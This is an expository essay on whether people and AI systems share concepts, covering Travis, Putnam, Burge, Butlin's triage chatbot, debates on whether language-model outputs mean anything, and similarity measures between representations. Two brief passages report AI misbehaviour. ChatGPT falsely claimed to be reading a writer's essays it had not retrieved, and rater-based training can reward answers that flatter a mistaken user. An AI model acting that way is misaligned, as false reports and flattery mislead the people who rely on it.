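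A young child may think that a taller glass always holds more. If someone pours the same quantity of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, the child will say that the tall one has more, even after watching the pouring. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the child lacking the concept of volume, which the adult has. An adult can't clear up the disagreement by saying that "more" means "a greater volume", because the child can't yet connect "volume" with a suitable concept. The glasses and the juice are the same for both, but their conceptual networks differ.

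Even so, the child and the adult may share one of the concepts. Rane and colleagues describe the child's and the adult's beliefs as contradictory, which requires both beliefs to be about the same thing, such as how much there is to drink. If "more" means "higher up the glass" to the child, then what she says is true and the adult isn't contradicting her. Fodor and Lepore raised the same difficulty about disagreement in their objection to holism. The child's behaviour could provide some evidence of what she means. If she is thirsty and insists on the tall glass, she probably means the amount of juice and is mistaken about it.

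### Whether a stable meaning lies underneath

When a speaker's use of a word shifts, the word's meaning may have changed, or only what the speaker conveys with it. Travis holds that a word's meaning stays the same on every occasion, though he is sometimes taken to deny that words have any fixed meaning. On his view, which he calls occasion-sensitivity, this meaning limits what people can say with the word but doesn't settle what the word is true of. What it is true of depends on how a reasonable judge would understand the word on that occasion. A reasonable judge is someone who is competent in the language and knows enough about the activity in question.

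Travis's best argument is the one behind the painted leaves. If the sentence and the leaves stay the same but the sentence goes from true to false, then its meaning and the facts about the leaves can't be enough to determine whether it is true. One could add a separate sense of "green" for painted things to the dictionary, but similar cases arise with other words. Suppose the only milk in a refrigerator is a puddle at the bottom. If Odile says "There's milk in the refrigerator" to Hugo when he wants milk for his coffee, it seems false. If she says it after Hugo was supposed to have cleaned the refrigerator, it seems true. Travis doubts that any finite list of factors would cover every case. Mathematics may be an exception, since it is hard to imagine a context in which it would be false to call four an even number.

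Some philosophers accept that the truth of Pia's sentence shifts but attribute this to an ambiguity. Many look for the ambiguity in "green", but Agustin Vicente looks for it in the noun, because he thinks the meanings of nouns contain a great deal of information about the things they name. "Leaves" could then direct attention either to how the leaves look or to what they are like by nature. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz tested this by having Pia show her friend a basket of the leaves and say only "These are green." The shift remained, with an average rating of 3.78 for the stage set and 2.36 for the chemistry study. Readers might have supplied the word "leaves" themselves, so Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz ran two follow-up studies, and they regard the results as preliminary evidence against Vicente's explanation.

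Some psychologists make a stronger claim than Travis does, though theirs is about concepts in the mind, not the truth of sentences. It grew out of work by Lawrence Barsalou, whose 1983 paper *Ad hoc categories* describes categories that people make up to achieve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". An old lamp and a box of comics may both belong in this category, although they have little else in common. Such categories are not well established in memory, unlike common ones such as fruit and furniture. *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026) explains that Barsalou seems to have regarded them as a special class, which leaves room for stable concepts.

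Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest that there are no stable concepts. They think people use concepts and word meanings so flexibly that the stability of these may be an illusion, and that people may construct every concept afresh each time they use it. Someone choosing a pet would then use a different concept of a bird than she does when planning a diet. If so, no two people ever have the same concept, but this is less interesting because no one person has the same concept twice.

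Athanasopoulos and colleagues support this view with experiments on how language affects thought. In one, English speakers watched a line grow on a screen and tended to think, mistakenly, that a longer line had taken more time. English describes time in terms of length, as in "a long night", whereas Greek more often uses size or amount. Greek speakers tended instead to think that more time had passed when a container filled up further. After some training with Greek-style expressions, English speakers made the same mistake as the Greek speakers.

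The training result suggests that people's ways of thinking about time are easy to change. However, the original difference between the two groups persisted even when a second task kept participants from putting the problem into words, which suggests that years of speaking a language had a fairly stable effect. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected to conclusions drawn from such research, arguing that people may tend to respond differently to a vague task even if their minds are structured the same way. Athanasopoulos and colleagues reply that he assumes a fixed underlying structure, which does not exist on the ad hoc view.

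Both sides could be partly right. *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* (Hernández-Conde, 2017) distinguishes the concept a person stores from the version of it she puts together on a particular occasion. NARS works roughly this way, since it stores many links for a term and uses only some of them for each task. The stored concept could then be fairly stable even if no two uses of it were exactly alike.

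The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argue that meanings in language are stable. In *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics* (2005), they answer attacks on the view that a sentence's meaning determines when it is true, so that anyone who understands "Rutgers University is in New Jersey" knows what would make it true. *A Tall Tale* defends their own position, which combines what they call semantic minimalism and speech act pluralism. Semantic minimalism is the view that a sentence has the same minimal content whenever people use it, unless it contains one of a small set of words such as "I" or "now". According to speech act pluralism, a speaker can also convey many other things by uttering the sentence, which vary with the situation.

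A minimalist could therefore say that Pia's sentence has the same content in both conversations, but that she also falsely conveys to the botanist that her leaves are naturally green. Similarly, the seller who brings out three armchairs and two other chairs has supplied what the customer literally asked for but ignored what he obviously wanted.

Cappelen and Lepore's best argument is that people can understand and repeat what others say without knowing much about the original conversation. According to a review of their book *Liberating Content*, they think their opponents have overlooked this. One of their tests uses reported speech. If Pia says "I am tired", the botanist can't report this as "Pia said that I am tired", because "I" would refer to the botanist. But he can tell almost anyone "Pia said that the leaves on her tree are green", whether or not they know why she said it. So "green"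 doesn't seem to depend on context the way "I" does.

The test is less decisive than it looks. *Moderately Sensitive Semantics* (2007) argues that Cappelen and Lepore's list of context-sensitive words is so short because they misapply their own tests. If the decorator tells the botanist, "Pia said that the leaves on her tree are green," and the botanist drives across town to collect some, he could reasonably complain about the report. A minimalist would have to call the report accurate but misleading.

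The minimal content is also hard to state. Cappelen and Lepore accept that on their view even "tall" may not depend on context. Their critics reply that nobody is tall without qualification, because a height that is tall for a child may be short for a basketball player. One could likewise ask whether the painted leaves are green without qualification. A minimalist can answer that this question is about colour and not about language, but then the minimal content is of little use to Pia's friends, who need to know which leaves to collect. Cappelen and Lepore acknowledge that finding faults in their opponents' arguments doesn't directly establish their own view of meaning.

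The experiments on painted leaves don't settle the matter, because readers judged whether Pia's claim was true. Some may have judged the sentence itself, as Travis's argument requires, and others what she was conveying to her friend, as a minimalist would expect. Even a clear result would leave Casasanto and Lupyan's proposal open, since the proposal is about what happens in people's heads. The word "green" could have a stable meaning in English even if Pia formed a slightly different concept of green each time she used it.

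## The view that meanings are shared through the world and the community

Externalists think the world and the linguistic community help to fix what an agent's concepts refer to, so they reject the premise that the agent's own links between concepts fix what those concepts mean. On their view, two agents can differ in many of these links and still refer to the same things. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates when she says in the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now," but the examples behind the view have persuaded many philosophers that an agent's beliefs can't fix reference by themselves.

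### Water, elms and arthritis

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) argued that two common assumptions can't both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must be talking about the same things.

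Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where people also speak English. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water, but its chemical make-up is XYZ instead of H₂O. Oscar lives on Earth and has a twin on the other planet who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same thoughts and feelings. (This can't be strictly true, because people consist largely of water, but the story could use a substance that isn't in the body.) Suppose that neither of them knows any chemistry. When Oscar says "water" he refers to H₂O, and when his twin says it he refers to XYZ. Their conceptions are the same, so something else must make the difference in what they refer to.

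The two cashiers who complain about "the manager" also use the same words to refer to different people, but everyone knows that "the manager" refers to different people in different shops. Putnam's claim is more surprising because "water" doesn't seem to depend on where the speaker is. A critic could insist that "water" on both planets means any liquid that fills rivers and quenches thirst, in which case the twins refer to the same things.

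In another of Putnam's examples, he could not tell an elm from a beech and knew only that both were deciduous trees that grow in North America. He still referred to elms when he said "elm", as deRosset (2022) explains in a course handout, because the word applies to the same trees when he uses it as when anyone else does. He relied on other people who can tell the trees apart, which Putnam calls the division of linguistic labour. He suggests that every community has some words that most speakers use without knowing how to recognise the things they refer to. For example, a diner who orders chanterelles is asking for a particular kind of mushroom, even if she wouldn't notice being served a different one.

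The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. A man tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh, and the doctor replies that he can't, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. According to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the man gives up his opinion and asks what might be wrong with him instead. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, including some in the thigh. There, the man's remark could be true. As McKinsey summarises the argument, the man in the imagined community has no beliefs about arthritis. Since he is the same inside in both cases, what he believes must depend partly on how the people around him speak.

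The man in the original story gave up his opinion when the doctor corrected him. This counts against the objection that he had a private concept all along, which covered ailments of the thigh, and only chose the wrong word for it. In that case, he would have kept his opinion and asked for a better name for his complaint. His response isn't conclusive, though, because people may accept a correction just to talk like everyone else. McKinsey also questions whether the case shows that the contents of beliefs depend on other people's usage.

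### What becomes of the argument for unshared meaning

Oscar and his twin have the same links between concepts but refer to different liquids, while the patient and the doctor have different links but refer to the same disease. If "meaning" includes reference, then a concept's links to other concepts don't determine its meaning, and people whose beliefs differ may still mean the same thing.

This view makes ordinary disagreement possible again. Two people who argue about whether dogs make good pets are both talking about dogs, and the pupil who says that whales are fish is wrong about whales. If the toddler who calls a fox "dog" is learning the word from her parents and will accept their correction, an externalist can say that her word already refers to dogs and that she has made a mistake. The case of the bird systems is less straightforward. If system B took over "bird" from English speakers,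 its conclusion that penguins fly is false. If "bird" is only a label in its memory, with no connection to anyone else's use, then the way English speakers use the word can't determine whether that conclusion is false.

Holists like Block, who treat reference as a separate part of meaning, can reply that the part inside the head still differs between any two people. Putnam's examples don't refute this, because they concern what words apply to. Burge's example is a more direct challenge, since he argues that the patient and the doctor share a concept and not just a reference. Even if Burge is wrong, the conclusion that nobody ever shares a meaning now applies only to a part of meaning that people can differ in while talking about the same things.

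### A chatbot that has never had a headache

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked whether externalism could also explain how a machine might share human concepts. His example was a medical triage chatbot that would ask people about their symptoms, suggest what might be wrong and tell them where to get help. Its only contact with the world would be through text. To understand a user who typed "I have a rash", the chatbot would need the concept of a rash.

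Butlin starts from the idea that representation depends on function. The function of a sentence such as "My skin is red" is to convey that the speaker's skin is red, and it can do this only if the skin is red. That is why the skin's being red makes the sentence true. Similarly, one can find out what the parts of a machine represent by asking what the whole machine is for and what information it needs.

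The triage chatbot is for diagnosing people and directing them to suitable care. It would probably do this by building a record of facts about the user, such as that he has a red patch on his calf and lives in the tropics. If the record is accurate, the advice will tend to be good. So the parts of the record have the function of tracking skin, rashes and places, even though the information arrives as text.

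A system that keeps a record of this kind might still lack concepts. A system with concepts can recombine them, so if it can represent a swollen ankle and a red calf, it can also represent a red ankle and a swollen calf. Butlin expects a good triage chatbot to need this ability, because it would have to recognise swelling in different parts of the body and use what it knows about swelling in each case. It would also have to consider possibilities the user hasn't mentioned, such as shingles, and choose questions to test them.

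The chatbot's concepts would then take over the reference of human words. Butlin describes three ways in which philosophers think this happens among people, and argues that each would work for a machine:

- People defer to those who know better. Suppose the chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and uses the word for marks that a user made with a marker pen. If the user corrects it and it changes its usage accordingly, it is deferring as Burge's patient did.
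- People treat a word and their own concept as being about the same thing without having to work this out. Someone who first hears of "prairie style" architecture acquires a concept that gets its reference from the phrase. A chatbot could treat its shingles concept and the word "shingles" in the same way.
- People use what others say to keep track of things they can't detect themselves. If you tell me whenever you hear a curlew, my concept can track curlews although I wouldn't recognise the call. A chatbot could track headaches by relying on users who say they have one.

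The obvious objection is that the chatbot has never felt a headache. Butlin notes that this reverses the usual case of partial understanding, because the chatbot could know everything in the textbooks and lack only the experience. He compares it to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It would be odd to say that Mary doesn't understand "rashes are typically red". Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, became an author and surely understood English. Some philosophers hold that only people who have experienced pain or redness can have certain special concepts of them. Butlin doubts this, but adds that even if they are right, Mary must have some concept of red, which could be enough for her to understand the word.

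But shared reference may not be enough for understanding. Butlin takes an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, in which two people are watching a man on television and don't realise he is the man they see on the train every morning. If one says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other thinks of the man on the train, they have misunderstood each other even though they are thinking of the same person. Butlin answers that such misunderstandings mostly happen with words like "he", which a listener has to interpret. With a word like "headache", both sides usually assume they are talking about the same thing.

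Butlin concluded that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, represented the word "skin" but not skin. Its developers had trained it only to continue text, and he thought this required it to represent only words and their patterns. GPT-3 still answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, which Butlin explained by saying that true sentences are often common. It could name the king before John because sentences saying that John succeeded Richard I are frequent, and it could be expected to repeat popular errors for the same reason. People could also use GPT-3 for practical tasks, but Butlin thought that what a system represents depends only on the purposes that shaped it.

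By that test, today's systems are better candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that developers now train chatbots further after the models have learned to predict text. In one common method, people rank the model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and the training makes highly ranked answers more likely. In the final version of the paper (2026), they set two conditions for a state inside a model to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of human writers, and training must have given it the function of carrying that information. If training preserves a state because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, the state meets both conditions, even though the model, like most people, has never been near enriched uranium.

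One weakness of this argument is that the training rewards what human raters prefer, and raters often like an answer that supports a mistaken user, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) note in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Some internal states may therefore have the function of pleasing people. The case is stronger for a robot that learns from whether its actions succeed. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of bodily movement. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot to bring about a result in the world, such as keeping hold of a cup, and that result doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

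Butlin may also have been too strict about pure text prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers found that these networks had states that tracked the position of the pieces and affected the networks' predictions. Knowing the position helps with predicting the next move, so even this training can favour states that represent something beyond the sequence of symbols. A board game has exact rules, though, and it is less clear that the same happens with rashes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the researcher Ellie Pavlick thinks people should settle such questions by examining what is inside the models, not by thought experiments alone.

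### Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

A machine's sentences might have meaning even if the machine has no concepts, as a parrot's words might. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this for language models in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

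Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, her word referred to the animal because that is what she had in mind. They think the point applies to all words, because sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves and could belong to any number of languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and which of the two is being spoken depends on what the speaker intends.

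The intention need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, one of which explains why she spoke. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable. The software cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and "bat" gets the same number in both senses. The model then learns which pieces tend to follow which, and the same type of network could learn from protein sequences or brain scans.

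Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but don't think it shows that models' words have meaning. The philosopher Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen, who think that models inherit reference from the community, reply that this intention must be very slight, and that they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even a slight intention requires concepts that models lack. On their view, readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence. A model's output can still be useful. When a chatbot answers a question about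 flying mammals with a sentence about bats, a reader who thinks of the animal will learn something true.

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably have no intentions to communicate, but they deny that words need such intentions to have meaning, even when people speak. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "rats". Her answer is false and she loses the point, although she never intended to say anything about rats. A doctor might also send a nurse a message he meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests a patient, she can fairly say that she followed the instructions she received.

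On this view, what a speaker means depends on which word she used and where that word comes from. "Racket" is two words with the same spelling. The word for the sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of sound. A speaker stores the two separately, and the one her brain selects is the one she has used. Something similar happens in a language model. During training, uses of "racket" near "tennis" come to have different effects inside the network from uses near "din". So although "bat" starts as the same number in all its senses, the model uses the surrounding words to tell them apart.

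This removes one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's better reasons for thinking that a model's words have no definite meaning. Both theories can explain Sita's mistake, since Stone and Stojnić can say that she selected the word for the animal. The quiz answer favours Stone and Stojnić's theory, because it is hard to find any intention that would make "rats" mean rats.

Pronouns are more difficult for them. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can settle who "she" is. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle more about what pronouns refer to than people suppose. They give the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to feel that the speaker has called Reagan "her" by mistake,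 even though taking the word to refer to Thatcher would make more sense. This is good evidence that such rules exist, but it doesn't show that they give every pronoun a definite reference.

The two sides also differ less than the titles of their papers suggest. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" and leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by its sentences. They think those sentences must have meaning for us to criticize them. For example, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, "every word", when it hadn't retrieved them. We can call that false only if the sentence means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the sentence is false given the meaning readers attach to it.

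If chatbots borrow their meanings from the community, they may also change those meanings. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the question of what happens to a community's usage once people read and repeat what models write. A word's reference might then depend partly on text that no expert wrote or checked.

### Terms that an agent coins for itself

An agent that invents a term has nobody to defer to about its meaning. Suppose a warehouse robot learns by trial and error which boxes to lift with both arms. It forms a category for them with an internal label, K7, that no other robot or person uses. Most of the boxes that trigger the label are heavy, come from one supplier and have a blue stripe, so the label's causal links to the boxes don't show whether K7 refers to heavy boxes or striped ones.

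Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition about function helps determine what K7 refers to. They note that smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong. Cells in the visual part of the brain can be wrong, because evolution selected them to detect edges and they sometimes respond when no edge is there. If the robot kept its category because it prevented failed lifts of heavy boxes, K7 refers to boxes that are too heavy for one arm, and the robot makes a mistake when it applies the label to an empty box with a blue stripe. In other cases the function may be less specific. If heavy boxes were also slippery, and lifting them with both arms solved both problems, there might be no definite answer about which property K7 refers to.

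Stone and Stojnić reach a similar conclusion about new words in a public language. They say that "bromance" referred from its first use to the real kind of friendship that prompted someone to coin the word, not merely to the coiner's idea of it. People could then learn more about such friendships and correct the coiner.

An externalist would find it harder to say what the terms that NARS composes while reasoning refer to, because Wang's definition gives them a conception but not a reference. The externalist would need to trace the statements that led to such a term back to the world, or find out what the term helps the system to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of an artificial system's states may not match human concepts at all, so there may be no ordinary word for what the term refers to.

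Two robots that had never been in contact could share a reference if each had formed a category whose function was to pick out boxes too heavy for one arm. If they later exchanged labels and corrected each other's use of them, they would form a small linguistic community, and one robot could defer to the other.

### Shared reference and different behaviour

Agents act on their conceptions, so a shared reference doesn't guarantee that they will do the same thing. Before he sees the doctor, Burge's patient might rub arthritis cream into his thigh, which the doctor would never advise. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches may bring back the wrong logs from the woods, even though she understood the request and meant the same thing by "elm" as the person who sent her. Conversely, Oscar and his twin refer to different liquids, but when they are thirsty they both say "water" and reach for the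 glass.

Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises this problem for language models. A chain of past uses may connect a model's word "Paris" to the city, but it doesn't explain how the model can talk about Paris, France, in one conversation and Paris, Texas, in another. Explaining that requires knowing which of the word's many associations the model uses in each case and which it suppresses. Two models could inherit the same reference from the same community and still differ in which associations they use and suppress, so that one gives a traveller useful directions and the other doesn't.

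Relying on shared reference can even cause a mistake. Suppose Burge's patient had never spoken to his doctor and typed "My arthritis is bad today" to a triage chatbot. On the externalist account, he and the chatbot would both be referring to arthritis, so the chatbot might record that he has inflamed joints and recommend a treatment. But his pain is in his thigh, which would come out only if the chatbot asked where it hurt.

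## The view that similar concepts are enough

Burge's patient and his doctor both referred to arthritis, but the patient was ready to treat the wrong part of his body. To act alike, they would also have needed similar conceptions of the disease. Some writers think that understanding requires only this kind of similarity. They accept the holist's claim that no two agents have exactly the same links between their concepts, but deny that this stops people from understanding each other.

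The idea dates back at least to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the German scholar of language. In a passage published in 1836, which Kabbach and Herbelot quote, he compares speakers to people striking the same note on their own instruments, so that "matching but not identical concepts are engendered in each".

The German logician Gottlob Frege was stricter. In 1892 he held that people connect different private ideas with a name but can share its sense, the way it presents the thing it refers to. Even so, he thought some variation in sense was tolerable in ordinary language. One person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and another as the man from Stagira who taught Alexander, but this does little harm as long as both refer to the same man. Frege could appeal to shared reference, but anyone who relies on matching concepts has to explain what makes two concepts match.

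### Fodor and Lepore's challenge to Churchland

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed an explanation of similarity in meaning based on neural networks. Each unit's level of activity can be treated as a coordinate, so a pattern of activity across three units is a point in three-dimensional space. Churchland suggested that the closer together the points for two concepts are, the more similar the concepts are in meaning.

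Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that closeness means nothing until someone says what the dimensions are. They discuss Churchland's sketch of a space for faces, in which one dimension is the width of the nose and faces that are close together should look alike to us. If we replaced the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, the distances would no longer predict which faces people find similar.

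The difficulty is greater when the concepts belong to different people, because their spaces may not have the same dimensions. Suppose one person believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that the second person's space lacks. Fodor and Lepore argue that Churchland's theory does not define a distance between these two concepts. People may also weight a shared dimension differently. One may think being well read matters a great deal in a philosopher and hardly at all in an engineer, while another thinks the reverse.

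To compare the two spaces, we would first have to establish that a dimension in one means the same as a dimension in the other. Fodor and Lepore made this point in a 1992 book, calling it "the old semantic identity problem back again". If they are right, similarity can't replace sameness of meaning, because judging similarity already requires some sameness.

### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

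Two maps of the same ten towns can have different coordinates if one has north at the top and uses miles, while the other has east at the top and uses kilometres. We can still compare them by measuring the distance between every pair of towns on each map. If the towns that are far apart on one map are also far apart on the other, the maps show the same arrangement.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered Fodor and Lepore with a way to measure representational similarity. Their method compares how far apart the same items are in each agent's representations, so the agents' dimensions don't need to match in meaning or even in number.

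Ratings of likeness can be used in the same way as distances. Suppose three agents rate how alike some animals are, from 0 for not at all to 1 for exactly alike:

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguin–chicken | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| penguin–whale | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| chicken–whale | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A and B both think that a penguin is much more like a chicken than like a whale, perhaps because penguins and chickens are birds. C thinks that a penguin is more like a whale, perhaps because both swim. The correlation between two agents' ratings puts a number on how well their patterns match. It is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one set rises exactly as the other falls. The formula is

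r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

where a and b are the two agents' ratings of a pair, and ā and b̄ are their average ratings.

A's average is 0.4, so its three ratings differ from the average by 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. B's average is about 0.43, and its ratings differ from it by about 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. Multiplying A's differences by B's and adding the results gives 0.18. The squared differences add up to 0.26 for A and about 0.127 for B, so r is 0.18 divided by the square root of 0.26 × 0.127, or 0.99. For A and C, the products add up to 0.01 and each set of squared differences adds up to 0.26, so r is 0.01/0.26, or 0.04.

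Three pairs are too few for a reliable comparison, since so few often match closely by chance. Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples, which make 196,251 pairs. They trained small neural networks to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, then measured the distances between the patterns of activity that the samples produced in each network's middle layer.

To imitate species with different senses, Laakso and Cottrell gave the networks the samples in four codes. Three of the codes recorded the strength of the light at twelve wavelengths, each in a different format. The fourth gave only each sample's number in the list, which was still a clue to its colour because the list went through all the reds, then all the yellows, and so on. Networks that used the same code but started from different random settings had correlations above 0.87 with each other. Networks that used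 different wavelength codes had correlations above 0.8, but this result is less impressive because the three codes already had correlations of about 0.6 or more with each other before any training.

A second experiment provides better evidence. Networks with three to ten units in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, but those that received wavelengths had a correlation of only about 0.23 with their own input. Their shared arrangement therefore wasn't simply a copy of the input. However, networks that received wavelengths had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those that received list numbers, although both kinds had learned the task. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the likely cause. People had also supplied the same five colour names to every network, so the experiments don't show that agents would form similar concepts without such help.

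Churchland called this work "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge". Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural network's space is the activity of one unit, while each dimension of a space of meanings is a property that things can have, such as being heavy. On their view, Laakso and Cottrell had at most shown how brains with different numbers of neurons could be in similar states. Fodor and Lepore compared this to asking how vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, a question that has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

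They give the example of two people who agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are. One of them also thinks of things as more or less alive, and believes rocks are more alive than turtles. It would be odd to say the two have similar concepts of a rock just because they agree on the other three dimensions.

Laakso and Cottrell's method can deal with this case better than Fodor and Lepore suggest. If someone thinks rocks are livelier than turtles, rocks should be unusually close to animals in that person's pattern of distances, and a test that included animals could detect this. But Fodor and Lepore are right that the method measures similarity of meaning only if meaning depends on such distances. Laakso and Cottrell take this assumption from Churchland's theory, and their experiments don't test it.

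### What a matching pattern leaves open

Agent C's ratings may differ from A's only because C uses "whale" for chickens and "chicken" for whales. If we swap the two words in C's column, the ratings become 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as A's, and the correlation rises from 0.04 to 1. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether C thinks about animals differently from A or thinks about them in the same way but has two labels swapped.

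The method therefore requires us to know beforehand which item in one agent corresponds to which item in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they labelled each pattern of activity with the colour sample that produced it. If there are many items, the patterns themselves may reveal the pairs, though three animals are far too few. In 2017, Lample and colleagues matched words across languages using only the relations among words within each language, without any known translations. This is possible because a large vocabulary has an irregular pattern, so few ways of pairing the words fit well.

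Two agents can also have the same pattern of similarities and refer to different things. Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth would give identical ratings for water, milk and mud, so the correlation would be 1, even though they use "water" for different liquids. Churchland added that a concept's content depends partly on its causal relations to the outside world, which could distinguish the twins' concepts. A similarity theorist who accepts this also relies on the externalist's account of reference.

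Correlation also ignores some differences that might matter. Suppose agent D rates the three pairs 0.9, 0.65 and 0.55. D's ratings rise and fall in step with A's, so their correlation is exactly 1. But D finds chickens and whales fairly similar, while A finds them almost entirely different.

Neuroscientists use the same approach to compare brains with computer models, because it is hard to match a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced it to the field under that name. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can mislead researchers about how a system works. For example, one agent might sort animals by whether they have feathers and another by whether they lay eggs. Their patterns would match for penguins, chickens and whales, and only an animal like the platypus, which lays eggs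 but has no feathers, would reveal the difference. Researchers also haven't settled on a single measure, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing methods and no agreed account of what makes two neural systems alike.

### Meaning without reference in language models

If meaning lies in the relations among concepts, a system might acquire much of it without encountering the things the concepts are about. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that language models probably have. They were replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use English words by eavesdropping on two people. The octopus might use "coconut" correctly in conversation but wouldn't know which object to fetch if asked for one. Bender and Koller concluded that text alone can't teach a system what words mean.

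Piantadosi and Hill object that this assumes meaning depends on reference. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there is no such thing. The stamps we have seen can't fix the meaning of "postage stamp", because we would recognise very different ones. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use scents. We would call these stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it will be delivered. Piantadosi and Hill argue that the concept's links to payment, letters and delivery matter most.

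They think that a model can learn such links from text because people's concepts produced the text, just as a scientist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered important parts of the way people arrange colours by similarity. They say that researchers who want to find out what a system means by its words should examine how its internal states relate to each other, not just what it was trained on.

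Piantadosi and Hill claim only that a language model's concepts are like a person's in many ways, and that more experience of the world would bring them closer. Their argument therefore depends on the view that meaning can be shared in degrees. They compare a model trained only on text to people who knew a good deal about water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O. Those people's concept of water already had meaning, and the discovery made it richer.

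The postage stamp example favours Piantadosi and Hill, because people make stamps for a purpose and anything that serves that purpose counts as a stamp. They say that someone with the right links can work out what a word refers to, but this is harder to believe of elms, since everything Putnam knew about them was equally true of beeches. They allow that reference matters for some concepts and treat it as one optional part of a concept's role, but it seems to account for most of the meaning of a word like "elm".

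### Agreement and compatibility

Some conversations may succeed even when the speakers' conceptions are not similar. Kabbach and Herbelot adapt an example in which one person has only met dogs the size of a chihuahua and another has only met dogs the size of a German shepherd or larger. One asks whether the other likes dogs. The other says yes, there is one at home, and the person who asked replies that they have just got one from the shelter. The conversation goes well, although they are picturing very different animals. Kabbach and Herbelot call such concepts compatible, meaning that they differ without conflicting.

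They used computer models to test whether two whole networks of concepts could be compatible in this way. Each model learned from a different body of text, which stood in for one speaker's experience. In one pair, one model learned from 17 million words of American speech and writing, and the other from 19 million words of Wikipedia. In another pair, one model learned only from research papers in computational linguistics.

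Each model started as a table of how often every word occurred within two words of every other. Kabbach and Herbelot gave more weight to pairs of words that occurred together more often than chance would predict. They then used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to turn the table into a list of dimensions, starting with those that accounted for the most variation, and kept the first 10,000. The top dimensions tended to capture general patterns of English, and the lower ones captured peculiarities of the particular text.

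To compare two models, they took a group of dimensions from the same part of each list. They then rotated and rescaled one model's space to bring its words as close as possible to the same words in the other. The remaining distance between matching words measured how poorly the two spaces fitted. As in Laakso and Cottrell's work, they knew in advance which items to pair, because both models contained the same words.

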